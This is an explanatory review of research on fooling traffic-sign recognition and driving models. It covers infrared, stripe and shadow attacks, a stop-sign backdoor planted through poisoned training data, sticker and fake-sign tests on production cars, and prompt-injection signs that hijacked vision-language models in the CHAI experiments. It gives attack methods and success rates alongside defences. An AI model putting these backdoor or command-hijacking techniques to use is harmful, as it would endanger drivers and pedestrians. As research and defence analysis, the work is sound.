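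These tests show that attacks can work against complete commercial systems, which the early sticker studies did not attempt to show. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the reactions included braking, steering into the oncoming lane and displaying fake road signs. The results apply to hardware from 2020 and earlier, and Tesla has replaced much of its driving software since then.

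### Infrared light, stripes and shadows

An infrared attack changes how a sign looks to an infrared-sensitive camera but not to a driver. Sato and colleagues (2024) did this by reflecting infrared laser light off traffic signs. An effective infrared filter on the camera would block most of this light.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested whether a similar attack works from different lanes by moving the camera sideways in half-metre steps. The success rate averaged over 90% in almost all configurations, but fell at some positions farther to the side, where reflections of the infrared source were more prominent on the sign. The researchers expect the attack to work on other cameras too, because sensors of this type respond to near-infrared light in much the same way.

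The newest variant is an infrared display that spins so fast that its separate points of light merge into a picture, like the rotating displays some shops use for advertising. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents it as a way around the limits of earlier infrared attacks, which used fixed patterns or continuous light and often needed powerful lasers. An attacker can change the picture or switch it on for a particular car. The display is still a physical object near the sign, so anyone who looks for it can find it.

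A different kind of attack exploits the camera's rolling shutter. In GhostStripe, from *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), light flickers too fast for people to notice but produces stripes across the sign in the camera image.

The attack is difficult to sustain because the stripes have a fixed height in the image, not on the sign. With a camera focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m high covers 75 rows of the image at 20 m but only 25 rows at 60 m. If each stripe is 25 rows high, the sign has room for three stripes at 20 m and one at 60 m, so the pattern on it changes as the car approaches. The pattern also drifts from frame to frame unless the flicker matches the camera's timing. Longer exposures weaken the stripes because each row then averages the light over several flickers.

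Casting a shadow on a sign requires no electronics. In this attack, a program searches for a shape whose shadow changes the classifier's answer. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) simulated the shadow by darkening part of the sign in images from the German benchmark. They also simulated patches of bright light and RP2 stickers. They designed all the altered images to fool one classifier, then tested them on four others. The table shows the share of signs that these four classified correctly.

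| Network | Unaltered | Bright light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 73.8% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 58.9% |

The shadows were almost as damaging as the stickers, although they contain no fine pattern. The two newer models, Swin-T and ViT, resisted both attacks better than the two ResNets but still misclassified around 30% of the shadowed signs. The tests used edited images of single signs, so the figures measure only how often the attacks fool the model and don't account for the way a real shadow moves with the sun.

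### A backdoor instead of a better sticker

All the attacks described so far exploit errors that the network already makes. An attacker with access to the training data can instead introduce a new error. The best-known example is the stop sign in BadNets, a 2017 study of backdoors. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a street-sign classifier of this kind that identifies stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carry a special sticker.

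The attacker adds copies of stop-sign images to the training data, each with the trigger t on the sign and the wrong label y*. Training then minimises the loss on both kinds of image:

sum of J(f(x), y) over normal images + sum of J(f(x + t), y*) over altered images

Most of the data is still normal images, so the network learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns that the trigger means "speed limit".

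A backdoor trigger can be almost any simple mark, unlike an RP2 sticker, which needs a carefully calculated pattern. If the altered training images show the trigger at many distances and angles, the network learns to recognise it in all of them, so a vote over several frames offers little protection. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because their images don't contain the trigger.

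Removing an RP2 sticker ends the attack, and a software update may make the same pattern useless. In a backdoor attack, removing the trigger restores that one sign, but every car with the manipulated network remains vulnerable. A backdoor attack is much harder to start, however, because the attacker must first gain access to the data or the training process.

### Patches around the edge

Recent sticker research has focused on making the changes harder to notice. Many earlier patches covered the number or arrow on the sign, where drivers look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the patch around the sign's edge instead. A neural network generates the patch to match the sign's colours and texture, and the researchers report success rates of up to 90%. They also printed altered signs and photographed them from various distances and angles. However, they treat sign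 recognition as image classification, a simplification that Lu and colleagues criticised in 2017.

Other researchers can't always repeat published attacks. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre propose judging the risk by whether someone can reproduce the attack from the published description or code, and whether a criminal could carry it out under real conditions. They point out that research code is often not mature enough for direct use. Wang and colleagues measured a 5.2% success rate with another team's printed stop sign, which suggests that reproducibility deserves more attention than it usually gets.

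### Training a network to resist

The most widely used defence is adversarial training. The developers attack their own network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. In mathematical terms, they look for network parameters θ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct class, so the inner step looks for the most damaging change and the outer step trains the network to resist it. The protection depends on which changes the developers allow, so a network trained on small stickers will not necessarily resist shadows. MohajerAnsari and colleagues note that adversarial training somewhat reduces accuracy on normal signs. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtains the improved network can calculate a new pattern against it.

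Simpler defences process the image before classification or make training less sensitive to small changes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared nine of them, excluding adversarial training. Each one reduced accuracy for at least one combination of network, attack and dataset. On ResNet-18, JPEG compression improved accuracy against RP2 by 8.7 percentage points but reduced it against shadows by 11.8. Compression probably weakens a sticker's pattern by removing fine detail, whereas a shadow has no fine pattern to remove, so compression only blurs the sign. The team's own method, which uses descriptions from a language model during training, improved the results for all three attacks.

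*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs themselves. In principle, the more two signs differ, the more an attacker must alter one to turn it into the other. Road authorities would have to replace a great many signs to benefit, and people would have to learn the new designs.

### Detecting the patch or the phantom

The software can try to detect the alteration rather than read the altered sign correctly. One method covers different parts of the sign in turn and classifies it each time. If the answer changes from "speed limit" to "stop" when one small area is covered, that area may contain a patch. This works best for a single compact sticker. A small cover can't hide an edge patch, which surrounds the whole sign, and a shadow may also be too large to hide.

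A second method trains another network to recognise attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that such a network would have to train on examples of their attack to stop it, so it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data. They think a related method, a network that removes the altered pattern from the image, could be effective, but it requires a large collection of attack examples, which is difficult to build.

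Phantoms are easier to detect because projected light lacks many properties of a real sign. The detector in *Phantom of the ADAS* examines the context, the surface and the reflected light. For example, a sign is suspicious if it appears in the middle of a tree trunk or has bark showing through it. The detector achieved an AUC of 0.99, meaning it ranked a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real sign 99% of the time.

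A manufacturer cannot use this number to predict how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold. If the detector wrongly rejects 1% of real signs, a car that passes 100 signs an hour will ignore one real sign an hour on average. Wrongly rejecting a stop sign is as dangerous as a successful hiding attack, so the software needs a safe response to rejected signs, such as slowing down or checking the map.

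### Comparing frames

Checks across frames work best against attacks that are brief or unstable. A real sign starts small in the image and grows steadily as the car approaches, doubling in width between 40 m and 20 m. A phantom that suddenly appears at full size doesn't show this growth, and poorly timed stripes may change the classifier's output from one frame to the next.

This check delays the car's response to a sign. If the car waits for a full second of consistent detections at 60 km/h, it travels almost 17 m before it accepts the sign. If the detector first finds the sign at 35 m, only 18 m remain, less than the 20 m the car needs for a hard stop.

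The tracker's settings also trade protection against hiding attacks for protection against appearing attacks. A tracker that keeps a sign for 40 missed frames can bridge a 2-second gap when stickers hide a real sign. But if a phantom gets past the first check, the same tracker keeps the false sign for 2 seconds after the projector switches off, while the car travels another 33 m. A sticker that works at every distance passes the growth check because it is fixed to a real sign and, like the sign, appears larger as the car approaches.

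## Sticker attacks tested on four production cars

Researchers have tested most sticker attacks on networks they downloaded or trained themselves. A production car uses a network that the manufacturer keeps secret, and software that decides when to display a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four cars sold in the United States. They presented the results at the security conference NDSS in February 2025.

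### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The four cars come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers added one untested car to the list so that readers can't link a weakness to a manufacturer. They call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to attack.

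The team chose hiding attacks that had already worked on networks other than the ones they were designed for. These were the object-detector version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), and FTE, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three and tested them under the original conditions. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, against 60.5% for the original. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

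The researchers did not know which network each car used, so they designed each attack separately on two stand-ins, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two networks and five functions gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one in three drives. They drove on an empty car-park roof on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and travelling at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit.

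The researchers judged each run by the car's display. The three cars that read speed limits show a new limit only as they pass the sign, where the limit begins. A hiding attack on the 25 mph sign succeeded if the limit did not appear then. An attack on the stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

### Two successes

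| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. When the researchers swapped the two networks, both attacks failed every time. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from C2.

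FTE had by far the best record on research networks, and its inventors had also reported success against a production car whose model they did not name, but it failed in all 30 runs here. Three attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but success on research networks was clearly a poor predictor of success on these cars.

The team can only guess why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. Cars take years to develop, so C2 may contain an older network. The manufacturer may also have set a stricter detection threshold to avoid false alarms, which would make a real sign easier to hide.

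Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so some of the 28 attacks that failed may still work occasionally, and the two that succeeded may not work every time. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed such uniform results, but three runs are too few to establish that. Testing one car already took more than two hours, and with 30 runs per combination the sunlight would have changed too much for a fair comparison. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs.

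The team also estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list. That assumes one model can represent a whole brand, and it includes the brand of the car that nobody tested. The study is better read as a test of four cars. Because the team didn't name the cars, C2's owners can't find out that they have one, and other researchers can't check whether a software update has fixed it.

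### Signs that stay in memory

C2 kept a detected stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign. To find out how long the cars store a sign, the researchers parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the empty spot.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, even when it had been visible for only one second. When the car passed the sign's position, a stored stop sign disappeared from the display, whereas a stored speed limit appeared on it. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores a sign's type and position and deletes them once it has passed that position. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it. C1 did not retain the sign in any run.

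Spatial memorisation makes a sign harder to hide, because a single detection can undo the attack. Wang and colleagues call it one potential major reason for the low success rate. However, C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and the only car that the stickers fooled has it. The scoring may explain part of this, since C1 passed a test if it displayed the stop sign even briefly. Still, memory alone cannot explain why only one car was fooled. Differences between the cars' networks and the two stand-ins probably matter at least as much.

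### All moments or any moment

Suppose that a car has ten chances to store a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack has to succeed at all ten, because one detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If the chances are independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An appearing attack that works just 10% of the time at each moment fails at all ten with the same probability, so it succeeds with a probability of:

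1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The appearing attack is almost twice as likely as the hiding attack to affect what the car displays, even though the hiding attack looks nine times as effective in single frames.

Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because the sticker, the sunlight and the network stay the same during an approach, so errors tend to repeat. In the extreme case where an attack succeeds at all ten moments or at none, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%. Success rates on real cars probably lie between these values and the ones calculated assuming independence. The 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues made a similar independence assumption, because they deleted detections at random at the rate measured for each distance.

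The success rate can also vary with distance, which an average doesn't show. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half has an average success rate of 50%. Against a car with spatial memorisation, a hiding attack with this pattern would never succeed, while an appearing attack would always succeed.

Hiding attacks are also less likely to work on a slow car, because it has more chances to store the sign. A car that can detect a sign from 30 m away and needs one second to store it has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only two at 30 mph. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of blocking each one, it would succeed in about 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The slow drives on the car-park roof may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

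### Re-scoring the published attacks

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without buying cars. They divide the distance d at which a network can detect the unaltered sign into n stretches, and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works on each stretch. At a speed v, a car that needs a time t to store a sign has m = d / (v × t) chances to do so. The measures for hiding and appearing attacks are then:

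SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is the number of chances on each stretch. If the attack works equally well everywhere, the formulas reduce to the ten-moment calculation above, with m in place of ten.

The team printed the published stop-sign attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m away and scored them both ways. The table shows each attack's results on the network it was designed for and its average over six other networks.

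| Hiding attack | Frames, own network | SysHA, own network | Frames, other networks | SysHA, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 loses most of its score because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m. The size of the drop depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The tests with hidden signs showed only that one second is long enough. At 30 mph, with d set to 30 m, the formula gives RP2 about 15% if t is one second and 2% if half a second. The published scores are averages over t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

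The average SysHA on other networks is 12.6%, which the researchers consider similar to the low success rate on the real cars. But the cars were moving at 5 mph, and at that speed the average success rates on other networks give a SysHA of practically zero, which weakens the comparison. Two combinations still hid the sign from C2 three times out of three, so C2 must have missed those signs at almost every distance.

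For appearing attacks, the new score, which includes memory, is higher than the old single-frame score. SIB's hiding attack appears about three times as effective as its appearing attack when judged by single frames on its own network. With memory included, however, the appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other networks, the appearing attack scores 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

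This makes some refinements look less valuable. Zhao and colleagues had placed one pattern inside another so that a fake stop sign would work both close up and far away. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2, it raised the share of successful frames by 22% on average. But SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler fake already worked well enough on a car that stores any sign it detects.

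The same asymmetry applies to defences. A defence against hiding attacks needs to reveal the sign only once before the car reaches it, whereas a defence against appearing attacks must reject the fake sign at every moment the car could store it.

### When the car stores the sign too late

SysHA does not account for whether a car detects a stop sign early enough to brake. Against YOLO v3, the rebuilt SIB attack hid the sign in more than 99% of frames between 15 and 30 m, but in only 57% at 5 to 10 m. A car with spatial memorisation would probably store the sign in those last metres, and this would count as a failed attack under SysHA. But a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, so it would still cross the stop line. SIB's score of 45.1% may therefore understate the danger to a car that has to stop by itself.

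SysAdv, the redesigned attack from the group's 2023 simulations, takes braking into account. It changes two things about how a program optimises the pattern.

Wang and colleagues' first change was to weight each size s of the sign in the image in proportion to 1/s², which matches the number of frames a camera records at that size. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, but a car approaching at a steady speed records far more frames in which the sign is small. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide grows from 25 to 50 pixels between 60 and 30 m away, and from 50 to 100 pixels between 30 and 15 m. The car spends twice as long in the first range, but equal weighting would devote twice as much effort to the second.

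The second change limits the optimisation to the distances at which hiding the sign can still affect braking. The weighting alone added an average of 20 percentage points to the share of runs in which the car failed to stop, and the distance limit alone added 28. Together they added around 70.

The researchers then varied the tracker and the brakes at 35 mph, including a tracker that kept a sign through 40 frames in which the detector missed it. The redesigned attack made the car run the stop sign in about 98% of runs on average, compared with 18% for the original. Applying the method to a printed T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors raised the average collision rate from 47% to 82%.

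However, none of the simulated cars had spatial memorisation, and the group did not test SysAdv on the four production cars. It selected only attacks that had already succeeded on other networks, and SysAdv did not meet that criterion, so the newest attack on the roof was from 2022. The trial cannot show how a production car would respond to a pattern optimised for braking distance.

### Tape on a 35 mph sign

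An attacker who owns the same model of car as the target can design a pattern on a stand-in classifier and then test it on the car, instead of hoping that it transfers. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier. They then tested the stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. The cars displayed 85 mph instead of 35.

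The team removed stickers one at a time to see when the effect would stop. It persisted even with just a single short strip of black tape that many people did not notice. The researchers had found a far simpler alteration than their original pattern by testing on the target. Wang and colleagues did not adapt their stickers to the cars in this way, so a patient attacker might exceed their 6.67%.

McAfee also showed that the misreading could affect the car's speed. With one early version of Tesla's cruise control, the driver could set the target speed to the displayed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the test driver did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. A driver who did not use this function would only have seen the wrong speed limit on the display.

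Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that such an attack was "quite improbable" in the real world until cars become truly autonomous. In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a Mobileye spokesperson suggested the altered sign would fool a person too, and said the camera was not designed for autonomous driving. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

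The tape changed how a sign read, whereas the stickers tested on the car-park roof were meant to hide the sign. How a car's memory affects such misreadings depends on whether a later reading replaces the first, which the roof tests did not examine. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work in the last few metres. If the car keeps the first limit it reads, the attack has to work from far away. Altering the digit itself might work in both cases, because the change is part of the sign at every distance.

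### Fake signs on production cars

When UC Irvine (2025) announced the NDSS study, it said that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. This overstates the result, since 28 of the 30 combinations failed and the cars were ordinary models with driver assistance. In the same announcement, Ningfei Wang says that spatial memorisation makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team had calculated this from tests on research networks but had not tried fake signs on the four cars.

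A later study did test fake signs on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector recognises as road signs. Wang and his former supervisor Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check. It also does not repeat the hiding tests.

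The researchers tested the pictures on cars from two unnamed leading brands. They drove past each picture ten times, with it either in front of the car or to the side, while an observer in the back watched the display. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for real signs, while 90% took ordinary signs for real ones. But fewer than half thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

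The any-moment rule also helps explain how a fairly unreliable fake could fool a car. At night, the fake stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect that spatial memorisation could still raise its success to 100% on a production car, but they did not test this on one at night.

However, a fake sign that appears on the display does not necessarily stop the car. In a simulation, Ma and colleagues tested their fake stop sign and three older ones ten times each. The car stopped for the new sign every time and never for the older ones. Detectors recognised the new sign from up to 30 m away, but SIB's poster worked only from about 15 m, which left the car too little time to react.

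## Written commands on signs and vision-language driving models

A conventional sign classifier assigns each sign to one of a fixed set of classes. A network trained on the German benchmark has 43 classes, none of which covers a handwritten board at a roadblock. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and outputs free text, so it can use any words in view.

This helps with signs that no short list can cover. In an example from Vanhoucke's talk in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a model is asked whether the car may park in a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 pm. It answers that the car may park there for up to an hour. The model treats the words on the sign as information and combines them with the time of day.

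The same ability creates a new weakness. In simplified form, the model computes its answer y as:

y = L(V(I), T(p))

V converts the camera image I, including any words on roadside signs, into lists of numbers. T does the same for the developer's question p, and the language model L processes both together in the same internal form. Nothing in this formula restricts L to following only the developer's instructions, so an attacker can try to write a sign that the model follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

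Even a misleading label can change such a model's answer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in the image reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. According to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), vulnerability varies substantially between models. Text can also do harm without changing the answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words that make a robot's model reason for too long.

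### Which cars use these models

Waymo presented EMMA, a driving model based on Google's Gemini, as research in 2024, and Fortune (2025) still described the company's work with such models that way. In December 2025, Waymo said the model behind its robotaxis includes a "Driving VLM" trained using Gemini. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear.

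Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that VLMs provide "hints", for example about a police officer's hand signals, but do not steer the car. They are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. A separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, uses a vision-language model in customers' cars. SMM's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* lists handling potholes, speed bumps and construction zones among the model's tasks. A later version shows the driver its reasoning at school zones and time-restricted bus lanes, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out OTA 7.0 system update*.

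The company has since moved to a vision-language-action model, which also produces driving actions. This model accepts spoken requests to slow down or change lanes (42HOW, *LI Auto i8 Launches*, 2025). It therefore has to follow some words and ignore others. The second generation is going out to nearly one million users (Internet Info Agency, *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10*, 2026).

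XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, planned to start delivering its second-generation model to customers in late March 2026, and Volkswagen is to be the first outside customer. According to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026), XPeng says its model goes directly from images to actions without an intermediate language step. If so, an attacker has no written driving command to hijack, although words in the scene might still influence the network in other ways.

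The details about the two Chinese companies come from trade reports that mostly repeat company statements. These reports show that cars on the road use these models, but not how much a sentence on a roadside sign would influence them.

### The CHAI experiments

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether written signs could take over the decisions of vision-language models. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI controls a machine such as a car or drone.

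The driving test used photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with signs digitally inserted. Through a research system called DriveLM, the model received six photographs from around the car. It then had to answer a series of questions about the objects in view, their likely movements and the safe options, and finally choose an action such as braking or turning left. In a typical scene, the car was waiting at a crossing while people walked across, and the sign was meant to make the car drive on.

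OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, answered the questions. Both are general-purpose models with no special training for driving. The attacker could submit images and see the answers, and knew the standing instructions given to the model but not its internal workings.

A program varied the sign's wording and colours and favoured combinations that worked on many photographs, much as RP2 favours patterns that work from many positions. In a drone test, signs designed for a single image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many images succeeded about 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones.

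The team also tested drones that had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without the sign and then with it. The driving and drone results are for images the program had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
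| Drone landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone finding a police car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

In the driving task, the attack on InternVL succeeded 51% of the time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Both figures also varied by about 15 points. For GPT-4o, the sign clearly caused the change in its answers.

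Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it recognizes text better. If they are right, a model that reads road signs more reliably may also be easier to command, unless its developers teach it which words to ignore.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In driving tests where the sign was meant to make the car proceed, the success rate on GPT-4o was 66% when only the wording was chosen, 58% when only the colours were optimised, and 84% with both. In one scene, a sign had no effect until the researchers changed its colours, keeping the same word. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish also worked in individual examples, so people nearby might not understand the command.

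### A correct description and a wrong decision

For the physical test, the researchers printed signs and used a small robot car in a university building. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. They put the sign on the second robot or beside the route, and varied the lighting and positions.

GPT-4o's explanations show that this attack, unlike a sticker attack, can work even when the model perceives the scene correctly. The explanations identified the robot in front, quoted the sign correctly and included the risk that driving forward could cause a collision. The model still output a command to proceed because it treated the sign as evidence that this was safe. A better object detector would not have helped, since the model had already detected the obstacle.

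For the robot test's comparison without an attack, the team removed the signs entirely instead of replacing them with blank or harmless ones. The effect was so large that a piece of paper alone is unlikely to have caused it, but a neutral sign would have shown how much depended on the words.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) says that self-driving cars may be vulnerable to these attacks. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence comes from edited photographs and a small robot tested indoors. The researchers did not test Waymo, Li Auto or XPeng vehicles. The driving test also covered only single moments, without LiDAR, a map or a separate check of the planned path.

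Such a check could stop some attacks and miss others. If a sign directed a robotaxi towards a pedestrian, the resulting path would risk a collision, and a system like Waymo's should reject it. A sign that falsely announces a closed road might instead cause a detour. The check would probably not reject the detour, because it is safe and legal, so an attacker might find it easier to disrupt a robotaxi service than to cause a crash.

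### One advertisement against three driving models

GPT-4o and InternVL had no specific training for driving, so the results might not apply to models built for cars. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research models built for driving. They used adversarial patches rather than written commands, and measured how well the patches transferred from one model to another.

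All the tests ran in the CARLA driving simulator with a single front camera. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, with the patch on a bus-shelter advertisement. A frame counted as a success for the attack if the model recommended driving on. In the other scenario, a billboard was meant to make a car travelling at 85 km/h turn towards a concrete barrier. The program that designed each patch used only the model's answers, about 6,000 of them.

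These are the success rates at the crossing:

| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Every patch succeeded in more than half the frames on every model, so a majority vote over the frames would usually give the wrong answer. The highway results were similar. Sticker attacks on sign detectors often transferred much less well.

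Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as an attack's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the original. For the Dolphins patch on OmniDrive, this is 58.3 / 76.0 ≈ 0.77. They report transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing and conclude that OmniDrive is partly protected by its different image encoder, the part that converts images into numbers.

The transfer rate of 0.85 they give for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive does not follow from their definition. The correct value is 72.1 / 71.7, or about 1.01, which means the patch worked as well on OmniDrive as on the model it was designed for. This correction raises OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate from 0.81 to 0.89, the highest of the three, so OmniDrive no longer appears to be better protected. It also slightly strengthens the main finding that patches transfer well.

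The differences between models are small, and each result comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a gap of a few percentage points means little. The study measured the models' recommendations, which a complete car might not follow.

Combining the answers of several models reduced the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but they still succeeded in 58 to 64% of cases. The researchers trace more than three quarters of the vulnerability to the image encoders, so defending against patches may require changing the encoder. CHAI signs, by contrast, work because the model reads them correctly.

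### Deciding which words to obey

A car could ignore all text that is not on an official sign. This would stop many written commands, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for using a vision-language model. For example, a worker at a roadblock may hold up a handwritten board that the car should follow.

Authentication, or checking who gave an instruction, works when everyone allowed to give one is known in advance. For example, Li Auto could limit spoken requests to people inside the car. On a public street, a valid instruction may come from a police officer or road worker the car has never encountered. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that the model must judge whether an instruction suits the situation and the car's task. They also suggest filtering suspicious text and training the model to resist hostile signs, but tested neither.

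### Using language only during training

Language can also make an ordinary sign classifier more robust without giving the car a model that reads text. LAMDA, the training method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared with nine other defences, does this in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the training images in a sentence each, including the sign's shape, colours and symbols.
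2. A text encoder converts the descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers, which stay fixed.
3. The classifier trains on ordinary sign images, with extra penalties if its internal representation does not match the text for the correct class.
4. The developers remove the text and the additional training components, leaving a normal classifier for the car.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

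total loss = classification loss + λ × description loss + μ × name loss

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The description loss is small if the image's representation is closer to the description of its own class than to those of other classes. The name loss accounts for similarities between classes. For a "limit 50" sign, ordinary training treats "limit 80" and "no entry" as equally wrong, while the name loss can reflect that the two speed limits have more in common. The weights λ and μ were both 1 in the main tests.

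LAMDA raised ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed signs in the German benchmark by 12.5 percentage points, from 61.4% to 73.9%. The description loss alone added 3.0 points, and the name loss alone added 4.9. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points when the team replaced the text with irrelevant content, so the meaning of the descriptions seems to matter.

LAMDA's largest gain against patches of bright light was 13.2 points, from 42.3% to 55.5%, for ResNet-34 on LISA, a dataset of American road signs. LAMDA improved results for every combination of network, dataset and attack in the study, but the smallest gain was about one point. After its 12.5-point improvement, ResNet-18 still misread about one shadowed sign in four.

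LAMDA raised the accuracy of all four networks on unaltered German signs from between 96.0% and 99.5% to about 99.99%. Such similar, almost perfect scores from different networks are unusual, and independent replication would make the results more convincing.

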